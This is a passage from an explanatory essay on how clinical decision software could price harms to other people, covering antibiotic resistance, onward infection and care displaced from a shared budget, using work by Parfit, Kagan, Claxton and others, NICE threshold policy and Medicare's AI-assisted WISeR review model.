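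Rough predictions still do not justify rounding the cost to zero. Imagine a million patients, each with a predicted gain of one hour from an antibiotic. If the predictions are right on average, the patients together gain a million hours, or 114 QALYs, while other people lose 260. If each prediction is typically wrong by ten hours, and the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving an error in the total of about 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000 hours, or roughly one QALY. Omitting the cost creates an error that does not cancel, because it biases every decision toward prescribing. An error that all the predictions share, such as a wrong recovery rate, does not cancel either and should be corrected, but it does not justify omitting the cost.

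Ignoring the harm to others would waste only part of the 260 QALYs, because many of the million courses do the patient more good than they do others harm. If the patients' gains were spread evenly between zero and twenty hours, counting the harm would change the decision only for the 11% of patients who stand to gain less than 2.3 hours, and it would save about 15 QALYs per million patients.

### Small chances and spare stock

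The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The mistakes include ignoring tiny chances of affecting many people, ignoring effects that nobody can perceive, and crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) repeats one of Parfit's examples, in which five people save 25 lives though four would have been enough. The fifth person has not saved five lives, and should have gone to save one person elsewhere. Dividing a country's damage by its number of courses is the same mistake, unless one more course adds the average amount.

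Kagan wanted to defend consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right, against the objection that many harmful practices consist of acts that individually change nothing. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but about one in 25 leads him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many others will buy that day should therefore expect to add

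$$\frac{1}{25}\times 25 = 1$$

chicken to the number that farms raise. The size of the crate makes no difference, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order and raises the size of the order in the same proportion. Kagan accepts one exception. A customer who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could be sure that a 67th purchase would change nothing.

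Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know something of this sort. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can tell that one purchase has almost no chance of changing the next print run, so its expected effect is close to zero shirts. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that goes out of date on the shelf. In his view, the chance of making a difference depends mostly on how far current sales are from the tipping point, and Kagan's calculation leaves out that distance.

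### Whether resistance has a tipping point

Kagan's reasoning fits prescribing antibiotics better than buying chickens. A prescription acts directly on the bacteria in a patient's body, with no wholesaler to absorb small changes in demand. Most courses harm nobody else, but occasionally one produces resistant bacteria that spread and kill someone. Giubilini (2019) makes this point in *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons*, calling each person's contribution to resistance "at least probabilistic". The American data that Shrestha and colleagues used imply about one death per 41,000 courses, so a doctor who writes a thousand prescriptions a year would on average cause one death about every forty years.

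Competition between resistant and susceptible strains could still have a tipping point. Chen and Fu (2018), in *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use*, modelled an infection with both kinds of strain. They assumed that the resistant strain spreads less easily between untreated people but has an advantage in treated ones. For some combinations of drug and disease, the resistant strain takes over once prescribing exceeds a critical rate. Below that rate, the susceptible strain dominates and the resistant one persists at a low level through new mutations.

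In a community well below the critical rate, one more course would do almost no lasting damage, as Budolfson's argument would suggest. The same is true well above that rate, where the resistant strain already dominates. Near the critical rate, a small increase in prescribing could do great harm. A fixed penalty weight would therefore work badly, because it would be too high at most levels of use and far too low at the critical rate. Chen and Fu found that the total burden of disease was lowest at the critical rate, so a cap just below it would work better than a penalty.

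The field data look more gradual. In the Israeli neighbourhood study, resistance rose steadily with antibiotic use. Tipping points could still exist, because combining data from many towns that each tip at a different level of use would also produce a smooth curve. But a doctor who cannot tell which side of the tipping point their town is on is in the position of Kagan's customer, and should expect to do roughly the average damage. Budolfson's reply would justify a lower charge only where somebody had measured the distance to the tipping point.

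### Helping without making a difference

Some collective harms seem to involve no tipping point. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses an example from Parfit in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert. Each of them can pour their pint into a cart that will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to feel, yet all the pints together would relieve his pain.

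Kagan argues that such cases are impossible. In his version, a thousand people each control a switch that slightly increases the electric current through a victim. If no single switch changed how the victim felt, he would report no pain after the first and still report none after the thousandth. Since he is in agony by then, at least one switch must have made a difference he could feel.

Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens. She points out that people sometimes think of their vote as real progress towards electing a candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the election, and she believes they are partly right (Nefsky 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*).

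Her account gives a reason to help but no amount to subtract from a clinical objective. If a course of antibiotics contributed to resistance without changing what happened to anyone, it would be hard to say whether its penalty weight should be two hours or two minutes. Resistance rarely raises this problem, because a resistant infection is easy to notice and even a small chance of one has an expected harm, though a later patient cannot feel the tiny increase in risk.

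### Antibiotics as a commons

The best-known argument for restricting antibiotics compares them to a shared pasture. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", each herder gains the whole benefit of adding another cow while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, applied this to antibiotics with a simple model:

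$$S(u)=I(u)\,E(u).$$

Here *u* is the amount of antibiotic use, *I(u)* is the health that patients would gain from that use if the drugs kept working, *E(u)* is the share of the drugs' effectiveness that remains, and *S(u)* is the health of society as a whole.

Suppose, for illustration, that *I(u)* = *u*(2 − *u*), which is highest at *u* = 1, where every patient who would benefit gets an antibiotic. If effectiveness falls steeply, as *E(u)* = 1 − 0.8*u*, the best level for society is *u* = 0.5, where the total is 0.45, compared with 0.20 at *u* = 1. Society would then be better off without half of the use that helps individual patients. If effectiveness barely falls, as *E(u)* = 1 − 0.05*u*, the best level is 0.97, and stopping prescriptions that do the patient no good would be enough.

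Foster and Grundmann say that nobody knows the true shape of *E(u)*, and that new drugs and better infection control could make it flatter. If the curve is steep, they think society might have to leave some mild infections untreated. Their model leaves out the benefit to others when treatment stops an infection from spreading, so it makes the case for restriction look stronger than it is for contagious diseases.

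Diamant, Baruch and colleagues (2021), in *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse*, modelled two physicians who each try to do the best for all their own patients, present and future. In the model, both still prescribe more antibiotics than is best for everyone, because part of the harm from each prescription falls on the other physician's patients.

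Giubilini proposes taxing antibiotics, but only for mild infections that would clear up without treatment in otherwise healthy people, and mainly in rich countries. He bases the tax on a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. He also argues that fairness requires people to do their share "regardless of whether or not they do make a difference". Nefsky's work gives a reason to doubt that fairness alone can support the argument. Someone who believes that going without the drug is useless will not see it as doing their share, so appeals to considerations such as fairness first need some explanation of how the act could help. Giubilini can offer one, because each course of antibiotics carries a chance of harming someone.

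A penalty weight produces nearly the same exemption for serious illness without a separate rule. A two-hour penalty can outweigh the benefit of treating a sore throat that is about to get better anyway. It would not change the decision in the hypothetical bloodstream infection, where the broad drug was worth about 2,100 hours.

### Judging one prescription and judging a rule

Kagan considers rule consequentialism, which judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if everyone obeyed them. A rule against needless antibiotics would forbid every needless course, even one that harmed nobody. He does not rely on this view, because consequentialists generally want the rightness of an act to depend on that act's own effects.

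The designer of a decision system can set this dispute aside, because choosing the system's rule is a single act with large effects. At one death per 41,000 courses, a rule that leads to 100,000 extra courses a year would cause more than two deaths annually. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, holds that people are obliged to contribute to a collective result only if they can raise its probability by an appropriate amount. The designer of software for a whole country would almost certainly meet that condition, even though a doctor deciding on one prescription might not.

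Buffers also protect the designer much less. If Richard would otherwise sell 15,000 T-shirts in a month, a single order for 4,000 more would push his sales past 18,000, and he would print 5,000 extra the next month. A change to a widely used prescribing rule is more like that order than like the purchase of one shirt.

The right price for a course can depend on whether the decision covers one course or many. In the invented town of Alder, where damage grows with the square of use, 1,000 courses cause $10,000 of damage and one more course adds $20. A rule that cut use to 500 courses would reduce the damage to $2,500, saving $7,500, or $15 for each course avoided. The rule's designer should therefore compare the benefit of those 500 courses with $15 each, while a doctor deciding on a single course should use $20. If damage were proportional to use, both should use the same price.

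Making an exception for one patient still does an expected harm to others of about two hours, the same harm that counted against prescribing the drug to everyone else. She could object that the doctor is treating her, not a million people, and that her exception would harm nobody in particular, but this doesn't change the expected harm. If something unusual about her makes the drug more valuable, such as an earlier infection that spread to her kidneys, it belongs in *B(a)* and may well justify the prescription. Otherwise, software that makes an exception for her will make it for every patient with the same record. A doctor who overrides the software can help her alone, though other doctors can do the same for their own patients.

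Diamant and colleagues show how such exceptions could undermine a good rule. Suppose the best policy is to treat only patients with a temperature of at least 39 °C. A patient at 38.9 °C is almost as likely to have a bacterial infection, so a doctor who sees the exact figure will want to treat her too. If the system reports only "high" or "low", the doctor cannot tell her apart from a patient at 36 °C and has less reason to depart from the policy. In their model, the policy is stable if the probability of bacterial infection differs between the "high" and "low" groups by at least as much as the overall probability. For example, if patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the system labels everything above 90% "high", the two groups average 95% and 45%, and the difference of 50 points equals the overall probability of 50%. The method reduces overuse by hiding information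 that would have helped the patient at 38.9 °C, and she could reasonably object to that even if she accepted the charge.

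## Transmission: the price of passing on an infection

Antibiotic resistance always counts against giving an antibiotic, but the spread of infection can count for or against a clinical decision. Vaccinating or curing a patient protects other people, while leaving an infection untreated or discharging a patient who still carries a dangerous microbe exposes them. A drug that only relieves symptoms leaves the patient as infectious as before, and may make them more likely to go to work and infect others.

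### Counting the chain of infections

Suppose that each infected person infects *R* others on average, where *R* is the reproduction number, and that *R* stays constant and below 1. Those *R* people infect *R*² more, who infect *R*³ more, and the total is

$$R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

At *R* = 0.8, one infection leads on average to four others.

Treatment rarely prevents the whole chain of infections, because the patient may have infected people before seeing a doctor. If it prevents *x* direct infections, it also prevents those that would have followed from them, for a total of *x*/(1 − *R*). Multiplying this total by the QALYs lost per infection gives the benefit to other people. To use invented numbers, if *R* = 0.8, a drug that halves the patient's infectiousness prevents 0.4 direct infections and 2 in total. If each infection causes a loss of 0.02 QALYs, the drug saves other people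 0.04 QALYs, twice what the patient loses from her own illness. The same formula applies to harms. If sending a carrier home early causes 0.1 extra direct infections, it causes 0.5 in total, or a loss of 0.01 QALYs.

The number *x* depends on the patient, while *R* depends on the community. A nurse on a cancer ward and a man who lives alone may have the same infection but very different values of *x*.

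The price is sensitive to small errors in *R*. One infection leads to 2.3 others at *R* = 0.7 and nine at *R* = 0.9. If these two values are equally likely, the expected number is 5.7, so software that used the midpoint of 0.8, which gives four, would set the price too low. The calculation also assumes that *R* stays constant for a long time. The first five rounds of infection account for 67% of further cases at *R* = 0.8 but only 23% at 0.95, where most of the price depends on a forecast of how many people will fall ill much later.

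### When the reproduction number exceeds 1

At *R* = 1.2 the series grows without limit, and the formula *R*/(1 − *R*) gives −6. Software that applied the formula without a check would count each infection as preventing six others, and would therefore favor decisions that spread the disease. The actual number of further cases is finite, because the disease eventually runs out of people to infect.

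*Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard model of an epidemic, which divides people into the susceptible, the infected, and those who have recovered and are immune. The basic reproduction number *R*₀ is the average number of people an infected person would infect if everybody were susceptible. Published estimates range from 1.1 for SARS to 16–18 for measles. Once some people are immune, the actual number is *R*₀*S*, where *S* is the share of people who are susceptible. Infections rise while *R*₀*S* is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. By the end of the epidemic, *R*₀*S* is always below 1.

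The effect of one more infected person follows from these assumptions. If *S*₀ and *I*₀ are the shares of people susceptible and infected today, and *S*∞ is the share still susceptible at the end, the model implies that

$$\ln\frac{S_0}{S_\infty}=R_0\,(S_0+I_0-S_\infty).$$

The bracket is the share of the population that has the disease now or will catch it later. Increasing *I*₀ slightly and solving for the change in *S*∞ shows that each additional infected person causes

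$$\frac{R_\infty}{1-R_\infty}\ \text{further cases, where}\ R_\infty=R_0S_\infty.$$

This is the earlier formula with the reproduction number at the end of the epidemic instead of today's. In the model, the final total does not depend on when the additional person meets other people, so we can treat those meetings as happening after the wave has passed. Most of the people she would have infected earlier would have caught the disease from someone else.

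For a new disease to which nobody is immune, the results are as follows:

| Reproduction number at the start | Share of people who catch the disease | Further cases from one more infected person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9.7 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.2 |

The price of passing on an infection is highest for a disease that can only just spread, and it falls as the disease becomes more infectious. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues find a similar pattern for vaccines when they account for people choosing whether to get vaccinated. The benefit to others peaks for diseases that spread quickly, but not so quickly that everybody gets vaccinated anyway.

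Today's reproduction number can give a badly wrong estimate even after infections start to fall. If the number began at 2, it might be 0.9 shortly after the epidemic's peak, and the constant-*R* formula would give nine further cases. The correct figure is still 0.7, because the reproduction number will keep falling as more people become immune.

All this assumes that the epidemic runs its course. Suppose instead that a vaccine will stop it after five more rounds of infection, while most people are still susceptible. At a reproduction number of 2, one infection now leads to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 others, in people who might otherwise never have caught the disease. With only one round left, it leads to two. A penalty weight therefore has to change with the state of the epidemic and what people expect to happen next. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out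 people keeping their distance when infections rise, which would flatten the epidemic.

A price for one patient can also be a poor guide to a whole programme. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues show that when the reproduction number is above 2, the first doses of a vaccine do less good than the doses that follow, because a few doses barely slow the epidemic. Vaccinating one region thoroughly can then be better than spreading the doses thinly. Software that valued each dose separately at the current price could miss the benefit of concentrating them.

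### Diseases that stay in the population

Some infections persist at a steady level rather than dying out or coming in waves. *Optimal Subsidies for Prevention of Infectious Disease* (Kremer, Williams and colleagues, 2020) models a lifelong, non-fatal infection in a population with births and deaths. At the steady level, each infected person infects one other on average, so *R* = 1 and the series again has no finite sum. The share of susceptible people settles at 1/*R*₀. Everyone else is infected or immune, so one more immune person means exactly one fewer infected person.

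The benefit of vaccination goes mostly to the vaccinated person if the disease is common, because she would probably have caught it, and mostly to others if the disease is rare. The benefit to others is zero for a disease that is dying out and largest for one that is just infectious enough to survive. In a calculation they call crude, Kremer and colleagues estimate that it would be worth paying $600 to induce a man to be circumcised if this cut the probability of HIV transmission by two-thirds.

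### What a flu vaccination is worth to other people

This effect is difficult to measure because American states with more deaths from influenza also tend to vaccinate more people, so a simple comparison would make the vaccine look harmful. Officials choose the strains for the American vaccine in February or March, and in some winters different strains circulate. *Measuring Social and Externality Benefits of Influenza Vaccination* (White, 2019) uses data from 1994 to 2016 to compare high- and low-vaccination states in winters when the vaccine matched the virus and winters when it did not, allowing for how much influenza circulates in each month.

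Raising the vaccination rate by one percentage point would prevent about 795 deaths a year in the United States, or one for every 4,065 vaccinations. It would also save 14.5 million working hours. White values the deaths prevented at $63 to $240 per vaccination, depending on the value placed on a life, and the working hours saved at $87 per vaccination. These are probably underestimates, because a poorly matched vaccine still gives some protection.

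Nearly all the deaths prevented were among people aged 75 and over, but most of the vaccinations that prevented them were given to younger people. White concludes that essentially all of the reduction in deaths is a benefit to others. Each age group's contribution to the reduction is less certain than the total, because the difference between the effects of vaccinating the two groups is significant only at the 10% level.

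Assuming each person saved gains five healthy years, a vaccination adds about 0.0012 QALYs by preventing deaths. This benefit is within the range estimated from the global figures for the harm from a course of antibiotics, 0.0006 to 0.0016 QALYs. A clinical objective measured in QALYs would leave out the $87 of working time, which is more than the lower estimate for deaths prevented.

White also studied Californian rules that required health workers to be vaccinated. The rules raised vaccination among hospital workers by 10.3 percentage points, from 74%, and reduced influenza diagnoses among inpatients by 20.1% in seasons with an effective vaccine. Each vaccination saved $131 in health care costs alone. Vaccinating a health worker prevented many times more influenza than vaccinating an average member of the public, so a single price for everyone would be far too low for hospital staff.

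The benefit of another vaccination can also shrink to almost nothing as more people are vaccinated. White describes an Ontario campaign, studied by Ward (2014), that raised vaccination among adults under 65 by 10.8 percentage points, to about a third, and was followed by a 92% fall in influenza. After such a fall, another vaccination would prevent almost no infections. But the United States still has an epidemic every year at higher vaccination rates, so it is hard to say at what rate the benefit becomes that small.

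### When transmission and resistance pull apart

*Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use* points out that curing a patient with an antibiotic both limits transmission and promotes resistance. Limiting transmission and limiting resistance often call for different drugs, because a broad-spectrum drug is more likely to stop the infection from spreading but causes more resistance.

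Bladder infections seldom spread directly, so this conflict did not arise in the running example. Suppose the same invented numbers describe a contagious infection, and that a drug that works halves the number of people the patient infects. Each new case causes a loss of 0.02 QALYs. The broad drug's 12 extra percentage points of coverage then prevent 0.12 × 0.5 × *R*/(1 − *R*) infections. At *R* = 0.8 that is 0.24 infections, or 0.0048 QALYs, more than double the 0.002 QALYs lost to extra resistance. When the patient's own gain of 0.0013 QALYs is included, the broad drug is better whenever *R* is above about 0.37.

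Which effect is larger depends on the disease. Althouse, Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2010) built separate models for vaccination against tetanus and measles, antibiotics for ear infections and antivirals for pandemic influenza. Measles vaccination protects other people, whereas tetanus vaccination does not, because tetanus does not pass from person to person. *Optimal Antimicrobial Use under Countervailing Externalities* (Delmond and Ahmed, 2021) describes each model as giving an unambiguous answer about how private choices compare with what is best for society.

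Delmond and Ahmed model both effects together for farmers who give animals antimicrobials to prevent disease. Without resistance, farmers use too little because they ignore the protection their neighbours get. When resistance is included, the best level of use can be higher or lower than what farmers choose, depending on which effect is larger. An adviser who considered only transmission might recommend subsidies that speed up resistance, while one who considered only resistance might recommend banning the drugs where animals need them. The model covers prevention in livestock, so the sizes of its effects do not carry over to treating patients, but a clinical objective that included only one effect could go wrong in the same way.

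### When to change the first drug for gonorrhoea

Gonorrhoea is a good test of this conflict, because it spreads readily and has developed resistance to every first-line drug so far. The usual diagnostic test does not show which drugs will work, so doctors prescribe without knowing whether the infection is resistant. Guidelines recommend changing the first-line drug when more than 5% of infections resist it. Changing earlier would make more first treatments work and leave fewer patients infectious, but it would also expose the next drug to resistance sooner.

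Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing thresholds of resistance prevalence at which empiric treatment of gonorrhea should*, simulated 50 years of gonorrhoea among men who have sex with men in the United States. In the model, treatment begins with ceftriaxone, the current drug, and switches to a comparable new one when resistance crosses a threshold prevalence. A third drug, ertapenem, is reserved for infections that the other two cannot cure. If treatment fails, men with symptoms return for another drug, but men without symptoms do not return and stay infectious.

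Yin and colleagues compared thresholds by net health benefit, which converts costs into the QALYs that the money could have produced elsewhere, here at $50,000 each. In their inputs, a symptomatic infection causes a loss of about 0.003 QALYs from illness and costs $184 to diagnose and treat, for a combined loss of 0.0067 QALYs. Treating a resistant infection with ertapenem adds a loss of about 0.021 QALYs, mostly because of the drug's price. One such treatment therefore cancels the benefit of preventing about three ordinary cases.

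The numbers of infections and failed treatments, the costs and the QALYs lost were about the same at any threshold between 1% and 10%. If another new antibiotic arrived after 30 years, a lower threshold was somewhat better because using up the second drug mattered less. If future drugs were more expensive, a higher threshold could be better. The new drug's arrival improved health far more than any change of threshold did.

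This is some comfort to anyone who has to set the threshold without knowing exactly how harmful resistance is. But the model assumes that ertapenem always works, which rules out untreatable gonorrhoea, the outcome that would make early overuse of a drug most harmful. It also leaves out these antibiotics' effect on other bacteria in the patient's body. Both omissions make resistance look less harmful than it may be, and accounting for them could favor a different threshold.

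Testing can ease the conflict. Many infections remain susceptible to the older drug after guidelines stop recommending it, and a laboratory test can identify them. Those patients can then take the older drug, which cures them and stops the infection spreading without promoting resistance to the newer drug. Yin and colleagues modelled testing only for patients whose first treatment had failed, and found small gains. When the model included both these tests and a new antibiotic arriving after 30 years, the best threshold fell to between 1% and 2%.

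## Displaced care: the price of drawing on a shared budget

When Yin and colleagues converted the price of ertapenem into lost QALYs, they assumed that the money would otherwise have bought health for somebody else. How much health depends on what a health service gives up when it has less to spend. That amount of health is the shadow price of the budget, and it can serve as the penalty weight for displaced care.

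### Deriving the price

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, studied an agency that has a fixed budget and more worthwhile projects than it can afford. They wrote about net benefits of any kind, but the same mathematics works for QALYs. Suppose treatment *i* would give *h_i* QALYs and cost *c_i*, the budget is *M*, and the agency can fund any share *x_i* of each treatment from none to all. It wants to

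$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i x_i h_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i c_i\le M .$$

The solution is to rank the treatments by benefit per unit of cost and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Weinstein and Zeckhauser give an example with five projects and a budget of 70:

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all |
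| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two-thirds |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none |

The total benefit is 180. One more unit of budget would go to project 2 and add 2 units of benefit, so the shadow price, λ, is 2.

Like the clinic with a cap on broad-spectrum courses, the agency can replace its ranking with a charge equal to the shadow price. The problem becomes

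$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i x_i\,(h_i-\lambda c_i),$$

which has the same solution and treats each project separately. Project 3 scores 100 − 2 × 40 = 20, so the agency funds it, while project 1 scores 20 − 2 × 20 = −20. This is what makes the method usable in a clinical decision system, which has one patient in front of it and cannot compare her with everyone else the health service might treat.

Health economists usually turn the price upside down and write *k* = 1/λ, the spending that yields one QALY elsewhere. (The letter *k* stands for an amount of money here, and no longer for a kind of harm.) The net health benefit of a treatment is then

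$$h-\frac{c}{k},$$

where *c*/*k* is the number of QALYs other people lose.

A treatment that costs £30,000 and gives 1.2 QALYs can look good or bad depending on *k*:

| Spending that yields one QALY elsewhere | QALYs lost by others | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 2.31 | −1.11 |
| £20,000 | 1.50 | −0.30 |
| £25,000 | 1.20 | 0 |
| £30,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The value of *k* can matter even for cheap drugs. The broad-spectrum drug gives the urinary patient 0.0013 more QALYs than the narrow one. At £13,000 per QALY, that advantage would disappear if the broad-spectrum drug cost £17 more, even before counting resistance. At £25,000 per QALY, it would have to cost about £33 more.

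The derivation assumes that the agency cuts its least productive spending first. If the managers in the example needed 10 units of money and took them from project 4, they would lose 40 units of benefit instead of 20. Real health services may well cut more productive spending, because some services are easier to cut than others. The useful value of *k* therefore reflects what actually happens when money is short, and it has to be estimated from data.

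### What the English NHS gives up

Claxton, Rice and colleagues (2015) made the best-known estimate, £12,936 per QALY, in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. They used differences in spending between primary care trusts, the local bodies that then held NHS budgets in England, with spending data from 2008 and deaths from 2008 to 2010. They related spending on each group of diseases to deaths from those diseases, then estimated how a small change in the total budget would alter spending in each of 23 categories of care, and converted the effects into QALYs.

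The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2015) objected that Claxton and colleagues had to make many strong assumptions in their estimate because data were scarce. OHE receives money from the drug industry's trade association, whose members gain when the NHS accepts higher prices. But Claxton and colleagues declared that OHE employed one of them and that several others had done consultancy or research for drug companies.

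The objection has some force whoever makes it. English records capture deaths better than other outcomes, but a hip replacement or a course of psychotherapy mostly improves life without prolonging it. To convert deaths into QALYs, the researchers had to assume how much spending affects quality of life. If it does more than they assumed, the true *k* is below £13,000, and if it does less, *k* is higher.

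Later studies have mostly agreed with the original one. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) says that estimates have "converged remarkably" and lie well below £20,000. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because all three of the later studies cited there have Karl Claxton as an author and use English data, so a flaw in the general approach could affect all of them.

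### Why NICE uses a higher number

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the NHS in England should pay for. For more than twenty years, its standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The government confirmed on 1 December 2025 that this would rise to £25,000 to £35,000, and the change took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. (An ICER is the extra cost of a treatment per extra QALY.) For now, NICE applies the new range only in technology appraisals, its assessments of medicines and some other health technologies. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold can be between £100,000 and £300,000.

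Neither standard range was based on an estimate of displaced care. According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, the old range reflected the judgement of the people who set up NICE, when no such estimate existed. Ministers set the new range. NICE says the change is meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues attribute it to pressure from the US government in trade talks and to drug companies' warnings that they would invest elsewhere.

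A government could have good reasons for paying more than *k*. It might want to encourage the invention of future drugs, or think a QALY matters more when it goes to someone severely ill. It could also add money to the NHS budget to pay for the new medicines, and the loss would then fall on taxpayers or other public services. But if the budget stays the same and *k* is £13,000, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one provided by a medicine bought at £35,000 per QALY.

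The drug industry based its case for the rise partly on inflation. *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, published by the industry's trade association, the ABPI, described twenty years of stagnation. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that a threshold meant to reflect displaced care is an estimate of what the NHS can produce with its last pound, and should change only when that amount changes. Inflation does raise the cost of nurses and operations, so a figure from 2008 probably needs some updating, but how much depends on what the NHS now cuts when it is short of money.

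Patients who gain from the new range are much easier to count than those who lose. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70, and manufacturers say 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026). Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that spending another £1 billion a year on new medicines, under the wider trade deal with the United States, could lead to about 4,500 additional deaths and a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually, or one QALY lost for every £8,300 or so spent. Claxton and colleagues' 2015 estimate of about £13,000 per QALY would imply a smaller loss of about 77,000 QALYs.

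A higher threshold can also raise the price of medicines the NHS would have bought anyway. If a company charges the most NICE will accept for a drug that gives 1.2 QALYs, raising the threshold from £30,000 to £35,000 per QALY raises the price from £36,000 to £42,000. The patient gains nothing from the extra £6,000, and other patients lose almost half a QALY because the money isn't spent on their care.

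A designer who wants software to maximise total health within a fixed budget should therefore use an estimate of *k*, even though it is uncertain. Using NICE's £25,000 in the formula would count only about half the harm that the £13,000 estimate implies.

### Beds and staff

Money is only one of the things that patients share. Weinstein and Zeckhauser extended their method to several limited resources, each with its own shadow price. A treatment's score becomes

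$$h_i-\sum_j \lambda_j r_{ij},$$

where *r_ij* is the amount of resource *j* that treatment *i* uses, such as pounds, bed-days or hours of a nurse's time. In the solution, a resource has a positive price only if the service uses all of it. An empty bed that nobody else will need has a price of zero.

Whether somebody else will need it is a matter of probability, and the probability climbs quickly as a unit fills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average of three other patients will need an intensive care bed during one patient's stay, that they arrive independently, and that no bed becomes free in the meantime. Admitting the patient deprives somebody else only if the number who arrive is at least as large as the number of beds that were free. If a patient who is turned away loses 0.5 QALYs, the price of admission is as follows:

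| Free beds before admission | Chance of displacing another patient | Price of admission, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.48 |

A patient who would gain 0.1 QALYs from intensive care should get a bed when five are free, but should go to an ordinary ward when only three are free. A hospital's accounts don't reflect this difference because they show an average cost per night, which includes the building and the nurses' salaries and is much the same whether the unit is empty or full. Software that priced each night at the average cost would refuse too many patients when the unit is quiet and admit too many when it is busy.

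The right price also depends on how far ahead the decision-maker is planning. Managers can hire nurses and open more beds over a year, so when they plan next year's services, they can reasonably price a bed at what it would cost to add one. No amount of money will add a bed at three in the morning, so the price then is the harm to whoever needs the bed next.

Staff time is similar, but spare minutes are harder to use than spare beds. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals' time really save money?* says that demand for care is growing faster than the workforce in the UK and many other countries, which suggests that an hour of a nurse's time is highly valuable. But ten minutes saved at the end of a shift may help no other patient. If twelve nurses each save ten minutes at different times of day, the hospital cannot staff a two-hour clinic with those minutes.

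### The money has to reach other patients

Net health benefit assumes that when one patient goes without, other patients get what she gave up. If only a share φ of the money pays for their care, the formula becomes

$$h-\varphi\,\frac{c}{k}.$$

With *k* at £13,000, refusing the £30,000 treatment improves total health only if φ is above 0.52. Below that, the patient loses more than other patients gain, and at φ = 0 she loses 1.2 QALYs while they gain nothing.

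The condition is easy to check for a bed, because the next patient in the queue takes it. A health service with a fixed annual budget probably comes close to meeting the condition for money too, since money it doesn't spend on one treatment remains available for others. But a private hospital might pay a saving out to shareholders, and an insurer might use it to lower premiums. Lower premiums are a benefit, perhaps even to health, but they yield far less than one QALY per £13,000 if the people who pay them spend the money on other things.

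### A test: automated coverage review in Medicare

The United States is running an experiment in which this condition matters a good deal. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring prior approval. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, where it is due to last until the end of 2031. Six technology companies, one for each state, use artificial intelligence to help review requests for a limited list of services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor who does not seek approval in advance faces a review before Medicare pays.

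Companies earn a share of the money Medicare does not spend. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment is based on average regional spending on the service if a company turns down a request in advance, and on the bill if it denies a bill. CMS then adjusts the payment for accuracy and speed. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company gets nothing if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.

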